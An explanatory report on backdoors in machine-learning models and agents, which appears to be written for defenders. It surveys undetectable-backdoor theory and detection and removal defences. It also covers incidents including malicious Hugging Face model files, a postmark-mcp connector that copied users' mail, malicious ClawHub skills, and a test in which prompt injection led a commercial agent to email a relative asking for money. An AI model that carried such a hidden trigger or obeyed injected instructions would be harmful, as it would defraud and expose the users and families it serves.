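*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly plans to sell applicants advice on how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model always approves them.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, the same technique that lets a publisher prove a file has not changed. The company creates a secret key and a public key. With the secret key, it can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key $vk$ can check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce one for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. The company treats each application as a message $m$ followed by some spare digits $z$, and adds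 a check to the clean model $h$:

$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \text{ under } vk\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a tester who could only query the model found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, that input would contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. Therefore, if no efficient method can forge signatures, none can tell the two models apart by querying them. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them.

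This result is stronger than the earlier estimates of how many ordinary tests would miss a rare trigger, because it also rules out finding the trigger by any search, however clever. Someone who has seen some triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The theorem would not protect the attacker behind the fraudulent assistant, whose backdoor is triggered by a trip abroad, because any tester can put a trip in a calendar. The attacker would need a trigger that only they can produce, such as an invitation with a reference number that is a digital signature of the rest of its text. No testing by query would then find the backdoor, but the attacker would have to send the trigger to each victim, because travel alone would no longer activate it.

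Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights. An examiner who recognised it would have good reason to reject the model but still could not produce a trigger.

### When the weights are open

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One of these is the random Fourier feature network, whose answer is the sign of

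$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\left(2\pi\left(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of numbers, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of its entries with the matching entries of another list, $g_i$. An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and then adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Without $k$, telling these $g_i$ from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the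 same problems being hard.

In this attack, the supplier runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. It could therefore prove that it trained the model as promised and still deliver a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the supplier. They add that such proofs help a buyer who only rents computing power, but that a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise is much harder to protect.

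This result does not carry over to LLMs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it needs a single layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model has many layers and weights whose distribution nobody can write down. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that, in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

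*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the backdoor and a set of statistical tests that try to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Such tests can expose a faulty implementation, but passing them is weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, which covers every efficient test if the lattice problems it relies on are as hard as cryptographers believe.

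### Obfuscated networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the result for open weights to neural networks in general. They assume that honest suppliers scramble their models before release to protect trade secrets. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, preserves what a program does but hides how it does it. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can determine which one a scrambled version came from.

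The backdoor also uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a short secret seed into a longer number that looks random. The proof compares three scrambled programs:

1. The first is the honest model.
2. The second is the honest model with an extra branch, which runs a malicious model if the input contains a seed $s$ with $G(s)=r$. The number $r$ is truly random, so almost certainly no such seed exists and the branch can never run. This program therefore behaves exactly like the first, and nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.
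3. The third has the same branch, but with $r=G(s^*)$ for a seed $s^*$ that the attacker knows. The attacker can now activate the branch. To tell this program from the second, a defender would have to tell the generator's output from a random number.

So no efficient method can distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one. In the version for language models, the attacker hides the seed in ordinary text. For example, a standard spelling could stand for 0 and a common typing error for 1. Kalavasis and colleagues have assistants in mind, and note that the malicious model might carry out unauthorised commands. With this design, an email with a few typing errors could trigger a false plea for money.

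Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They assume that a suitable way of hiding the seed exists, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical. Correcting the spelling of every message before it reaches the model would disable this trigger, although Kalavasis and colleagues expect that modified attacks could get around such fixes. Their result also depends on honest suppliers scrambling their models. Publishers of open models normally release plain weights, so a buyer could treat scrambling itself as suspicious.

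Work from 2026 tries to avoid scrambling. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks. In experiments, defences that examine the weights failed to stop it. The formal proof covers only an idealised setting, because a full proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* makes the strongest claim, that no detector could find its backdoor even with unlimited computing power. It studies small changes to an input that greatly change a network's output, so it does not directly describe an agent that takes a series of actions.

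### A game between attacker and defender

In these theorems, the defender examines a model before use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to decide at run time whether the input the model has just received is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution $D$ of inputs.
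2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at the trigger, but may differ on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall:

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*),\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description, and would be right half the time by guessing.

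The trigger must be drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the clean function. Suppose instead that the attacker knew the trigger $x^*$ from the start, and that every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. The attacker could then choose a clean function that answers "yes" only to $x^*$ and a backdoored function that answers "yes" only to some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function with a single random "yes" and an unrelated input to which it answers "no", so no method could do better than guessing.

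A guarantee that assumes a random trigger may not hold against a real attacker, who chooses the trigger for a purpose. In the fraudulent assistant, for example, the attacker chose a trip abroad as the trigger.

### When defence is possible, and when it is fast enough

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how varied the class of functions is. The usual measure is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of "yes" and "no" answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible chance of winning is

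$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To do so, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs. The chance that the sample includes an answer the attacker changed is at most one in five. The defender uses the sample to predict the answer to the input in question, repeats this with fresh samples, and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

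Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. Each sample then contains 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the bound in the proof gives an error rate of about 1.5%. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, each sample contains only 2,000 inputs and the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. This defence therefore works best against very rare backdoors, which ordinary tests are least likely to find.

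In general, this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that none exists for the class of all programs of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the attacker starts with a program whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The attacker then reverses the answer at the trigger and scrambles the program. The defender can neither predict the right answer from the other answers nor see the change in the scrambled program.

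However, a defender who had the original key could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that defence might be feasible for someone who knows how a model was made, even when having the finished model alone is not enough. This is a theoretical reason for a buyer to ask for a supplier's training data and records.

The theorem rules out a single efficient defence that works for every program, but some narrower classes of program can still be easy to defend. Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until they reach an answer, are one example. If all inputs are equally likely, a path of $k$ questions handles a share $2^{-k}$ of them. In a clean tree with 1,000 possible endings, at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$ of the inputs, or about 0.1%, take a path of 20 or more questions. If a backdoor changes no more than $2^{-40}$ of all answers, the trigger's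 path in the clean tree and its path in the backdoored tree must total at least 40 questions. Because the trigger is random, its path in the clean tree probably has fewer than 20 questions. Its path in the backdoored tree must then have more than 20, so the defender can catch it by flagging inputs that take long paths.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reached its answer. The anomaly detector that Yang and colleagues tried on shopping agents has a similar aim, since it looks for unusual internal activity. But Christiano and colleagues also describe a logical formula altered to give a wrong answer to one input. Even on that input, every part of the formula receives only combinations of signals that are common in normal use, so a check for rare combinations would find nothing.

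### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. To answer a question, the defender asks the suspect model other, random questions and works out the answer from its responses, never relying on its response to the original question.

Suppose the correct function is $f(x)=7x \bmod 101$, the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 101. The defender knows that the function multiplies by some fixed number, but not that the number is 7. The suspect program $\tilde f$ is wrong for 5 of the 101 possible inputs. One of these is 20, for which it returns 0 instead of 39. A function of this kind satisfies

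$$f(x)=f(x+u)-f(u) \pmod{101}$$

for every $u$. The defender picks $u$ at random, say 50, and asks the program about 70 and 50. It returns 86 and 47, and the difference is 39, the right answer.

The attacker may have chosen the input 20 but did not choose $u$, so each of the two questions is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is therefore at most 10 in 101. If the defender repeats this with 15 random values of $u$ and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 3 in 100,000, even though the defender never learns that 20 was a trigger.

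In this small example, one trustworthy answer to a well-chosen question would have revealed the number 7. The method becomes worthwhile for functions of many variables, because learning a linear function of $n$ variables from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. The basic method of Goldwasser and colleagues needs no new examples, and the number of questions it requires does not depend on $n$. However, small errors in the suspect model's answers can grow by a factor proportional to $n$.

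They prove similar results for polynomials, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender obtains a complete clean model. All these guarantees have three conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random examples.
- The defender must know how the inputs are distributed. In these theorems, all inputs are equally likely.
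- The correct answers must closely follow a pattern of a known kind, such as a linear function, and the attacker must not control that pattern.

When the answers to a task's questions follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removing a backdoor can then take about as much data as training a new model. They assume that the attacker can choose the trigger but not the task, which is the reverse of the assumption in Christiano and colleagues' game.

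The 2022 paper on planting backdoors proves a different guarantee, for triggers that change an input only slightly. The defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This cancels the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, and the answers stay accurate if the correct answer changes only gradually with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can get around this defense with a larger trigger.

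### What the theorems imply for agents

The impossibility results apply to attackers who build or train the model themselves, not to a data supplier who plants a backdoor with a few dozen poisoned traces. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest, without proving it, that someone with the weights could probably detect a backdoor planted through poisoned data, because statistical defences can pick up signs of it. If so, when a detector misses a backdoor in an experiment, as happened with the shopping agents, a weak detector is a more likely explanation than a mathematical barrier.

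A publisher of finished weights has the control that the theorems assume, so it could in principle build in a signature check and protect it from later training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training no longer changes it. But a buyer who fine-tuned such a model would notice that the training had no effect, and the theorem doesn't cover other ways of changing a model, such as pruning.

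Checks on tool calls can still stop the payload of a backdoor that nobody can detect in advance. The impossibility result of Christiano and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes a defender who has no independent way of knowing the right answer, while the software around the assistant can compare each call with the user's request.

So far, the removal results are of little use to someone buying an assistant. Self-correction would need a rule for combining what the assistant does on two random days into the right action for today, and nobody has such a rule for writing messages. Real mailboxes are also far from uniformly random. Some of an assistant's smaller jobs do have the necessary structure, such as currency conversion, which is linear, so a defender could check a suspect converter by asking it about other amounts. Deciding whether to ask someone's family for money has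 no comparable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that related techniques could eventually work for real-world models.

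## What has been seen in deployed systems

There appears to be no public account of a released agent or model whose weights held a malicious backdoor, or of such a backdoor causing a personal assistant to commit fraud. For a case in a released product to become public, someone has to notice the attack, trace its cause and publish the finding. In the experiments described so far, researchers knew where to look because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

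The search behind that statement was limited. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* looked for a more elaborate attack, in which a dormant rule spreads to many agents and later makes them cause damage together. It found no complete example in the evidence it reviewed up to 5 August 2026, but does not claim to be exhaustive. One web search and one search of research papers also found no malicious backdoor in a released model's weights, but neither covered news archives.

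The closest case is PoisonGPT, a model altered to insert lies. Its makers uploaded it to a public site, where it looked just like the original. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites it as proof that the threat has already appeared "in the wild", but also calls it a demonstration. PoisonGPT shows that someone can publish such a model, but it isn't evidence that a criminal has done so.

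Attackers have, however, planted malicious code in model files, in tools that agents use, and in add-ons.

### Model files that run code when loaded

Some model formats can contain program instructions as well as weights. In one common format, called pickle, the computer runs those instructions while it loads the model, so an attacker can take over the computer before the model processes any text. Security companies often call this a backdoor, although it doesn't involve the weights, because the hidden program typically opens a "reverse shell", a connection through which the attacker can send commands to the victim's computer.

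*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a 2024 report by the security company JFrog, describes about 100 models with harmful payloads on Hugging Face. One opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers might be behind it. JFrog let the attacker's server connect to a decoy computer with fake secrets, but the server sent no commands before the connection ended a day later. Many other suspicious uploads were harmless tests, such as a model that opened the calculator.

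In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scanner had missed, probably because of an unusual compression format. It also found that the scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous instructions, whereas the loading software executed instructions as it read them. If a file broke off after the malicious part, that part could therefore run without the scanner detecting it. Hugging Face removed the two models within a day and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like proofs of concept.

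In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested models by running them instead of only inspecting their files. Their program, ModelShield, loads each model, gives it a made-up input where needed, and records the system calls it makes, such as those to open a file or contact a server. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face.

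They describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was disguised as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes and contained a reverse shell. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. The other was disguised as an adapter and sent details of the victim's computer to outside servers. By 19 August, further scans of 224,164 models had found another 105 malicious ones, including two more pieces of real-world malware. ModelShield detected one of those within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Many such downloads are probably automated, so the counts are a poor guide to the number of victims.

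ModelShield also misses some attacks. Other scanners flagged 565 models in a subset of 10,000, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. If it missed the same share throughout the main scan, that scan contained about 66 malicious models rather than 41.

The same check is a reason to distrust much larger totals. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. These are unconfirmed warnings. If they were correct as rarely as the 565 flags, only about 730 of the 51,700 models would be malicious, although Protect AI's scanner may be more or less accurate.

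In every confirmed case where these companies and researchers describe the payload, the malicious part was code. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format, which prevents this kind of attack by storing only weights, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. ModelShield would probably miss such a backdoor too, because nothing suspicious reaches the operating system until the agent's software carries out a tool call.

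### An email connector that copied its users' mail

Assistants usually send email through a separate program. One such program, postmark-mcp, connected assistants to the commercial email service Postmark through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to tools. It worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

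The security company Koi discovered this in 2025 when its monitoring software flagged a change in the new version's behaviour. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating it.

Nobody knows how many people had email stolen. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and gives about 1,640 total downloads before the package was removed. That total is little more than a week's downloads at Koi's rate, and some may have been of clean versions, so 300 organisations could be too many. The package's author deleted it from the public site after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept forwarding email.

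The fault was in the connector's code, and the assistant's model could have been sound. The model issued a correct tool call, and the connector then added the extra recipient. A monitor that checked only the tool call would have missed the change, but the extra recipient appeared in email logs.

Koi and Postmark both call the added line a backdoor, but it had no trigger like the fraudulent assistant's, since it copied every message. The earlier clean versions hid it. A company that tested version 1.0.15 thoroughly and then accepted updates automatically would have installed the malicious version without testing it.

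### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent software on which Dai and colleagues tested their multi-session backdoor, lets users install skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to come from one campaign. These skills listed another program as a requirement, and that program was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data.

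*MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same trick in 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories, and describes most of the collection as conventional malware repackaged as skills. Two of the skills that Koi found hid their malicious code better. They searched a betting market as advertised, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code opened a reverse shell whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

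Counts of malicious skills vary widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a second security team that had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a later copy of the whole marketplace. Automated analysis flagged 2,473 skills as suspicious, and further tests and manual review confirmed that 627 of them were malicious.

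| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, continued scan | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The falling share does not prove that attackers lost interest, because the marketplace grew, its operators removed skills, and the two groups used different methods. The totals also depend on how copies are counted. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills and counted republished copies separately. It warned that its reviewers had not had time to check everything their scanner flagged. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills in the April count could still be identified in the marketplace's records.

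None of these counts measures how many users were harmed. Download figures would help little, because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular.

Two later skills were more like the fraudulent assistant because they used the agent itself to make money. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found them among five malicious skills that ClawHub's new screening had failed to block between February and May 2026. One gave financial advice and instructed the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after installation.

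The other skill led agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet. The scheme let the operator buy a new digital token cheaply before the agents received any, then sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for public demand. Unit 42 calls this financial fraud but does not say how many agents took part or how much money was involved. ClawHub's operators deleted all five skills.

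In both cases a reviewer could read the malicious instructions in the skill's text. The agents' weights were unaltered, and the behaviour did not depend on a hidden trigger. These skills show that people will try to profit from agents that act on a user's behalf, but not that anyone has trained a model for that purpose.

### A commercial agent that asked "Mom" for money

The payload in the running example, a false plea to a relative, has worked on a commercial product in a test. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, attacked Computer Use, an agent that Anthropic released in October 2024 and that operates a computer much as a person would. The attack was an indirect prompt injection, and it had four steps:

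1. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent looks for information on a well-known site such as Reddit.
2. It comes across a post by the attacker, which claims that the user is testing how the agent handles urgent email.
3. The post sends it to the attacker's website, which supplies a message and tells the agent to send it to a contact such as "Mom".
4. The agent opens the user's email account, finds the contact and sends the message.

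Li and colleagues tested two messages, one asking the parent to send money and the other asking for credit card details. They tried each message five times, and the agent sent the email in all ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 74% at 95% confidence. They measured success from the point at which the agent came across the post, so the result doesn't include the chance that an agent would come across it.

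Li and colleagues also assumed a risky setup in which the user had put the email login details in the agent's standing instructions, because Computer Use could not start with the account already open. They had planned to attack MultiOn, which worked inside the user's own browser and could use accounts already open there, but its service had closed by then. Their paper's introduction lists both agents as victims of the email attack, but all ten recorded trials used Computer Use.

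These results are too old to indicate how secure any current product is, since Anthropic has released many newer models. They still show that an agent could carry out every action the fraud requires, from finding the relative to sending the plea, and that nothing in that setup stopped it.

The recipient and wording came from the attacker's website, not from a tendency planted in the agent, so the messages are not evidence of a backdoor. In a related test of credit card theft, the same agent gave up the card details in all ten trials when a Reddit post sent it to the malicious site, and in none when the researchers gave it the site's address directly. The attack therefore relied on the agent's misplaced trust in Reddit.

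### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

Investigators found the malicious files, the connector and the skills by examining code and what it did. Few people examine model weights this way. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) notes that users of open models do not necessarily screen the weights for hidden behaviour before deploying a model.

Routine benchmarks missed SilentCall's backdoor and can miss others. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model designed backdoors for three small open models by editing their weights, without training. The attack success rate reached 99.2%, while accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed by 0.07 percentage points. One edit altered 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights.

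Even if a backdoor fired, the victims might blame something else. A family that received a false plea from a relative's real account would probably suspect a stolen password. An investigator who traced the message to the assistant would still have to rule out prompt injection, poisoned memory and a malicious skill. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that all of these can leave the same record of tool calls. According to Microsoft, unintentional faults in a model or its production can also cause behaviour that looks like a backdoor. To prove that the weights were responsible, the investigator would have to obtain them and reproduce the behaviour without the suspect tools and instructions.

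Suppose attackers have used $k$ backdoored models, and each has an independent probability $d$ that someone identifies the backdoor and publishes the finding. The probability of no reports at all is then

$$(1-d)^k$$

If the chance $d$ of hearing about any one backdoored model is 1%, an invented value, there is a 61% chance of hearing nothing about 50 such models, but only a 5% chance of hearing nothing about 300. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence about whether a few exist. It is stronger evidence against widespread use, but how much stronger depends on $d$, which nobody has measured.

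Criminals may also have had little reason to backdoor a model. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, publishing on ClawHub required only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old. To use a backdoored model, a criminal would have to alter it, test it and persuade people to adopt it. Easier attacks may therefore explain the lack of reported cases, which could change if marketplaces blocked those attacks.

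### What signatures, hashes and inventories can show

Provenance measures show where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. They include digital signatures, hashes and inventories. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one weight changes the hash. An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists a product's components and their suppliers.

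These measures could have helped in several of the recorded cases. A signature check would have shown that Postmark had not published postmark-mcp. A user who accepted only files with the hash of version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean version. The tiny file passed off as a language model would not have matched the hash of any genuine release. ClawHub did not tie publications to verified identities, and doing so would at least have made it harder for the twelve accounts to publish over a thousand malicious skills.

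An inventory is most useful after a backdoor is discovered, when a company needs to know whether it uses the affected component. Koi observes that companies often leave assistants' connectors out of their inventories. Many therefore could not have said whether they used postmark-mcp.

These checks would not expose the fraudulent assistant if its supplier had planted the backdoor before signing the files, because they only compare a file with what the supplier released. The edit of 6,144 numbers would change the file's hash, but a buyer could detect that only with the hash of a clean original.

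Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* says that component inventories and code analysis are poorly suited to finding backdoors inside models. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* recommends that users of shared models both check a model's provenance and test its behaviour on varied kinds of text.

### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify the threat

Three widely used catalogues cover backdoored models, mostly under broader headings. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. AISLE places backdoored models under two of them, "Supply Chain" (LLM03), which covers a developer adopting a stranger's model, and "Data and Model Poisoning" (LLM04), which covers planting the backdoor. OWASP's advice includes vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory, checking signatures and hashes, and testing third-party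 models with hostile inputs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies backdoors as a form of poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. To protect the supply chain, it recommends scanning model files for vulnerabilities, using formats that cannot run code, and verifying data downloaded from the web.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two relevant catalogues. ATT&CK describes techniques for attacking computers in general, and Ali and Case used it to label what their malicious files did, such as opening a command shell. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, including poisoning training data and publishing poisoned models. Its recommended measures include verifying files and testing models for backdoor triggers.
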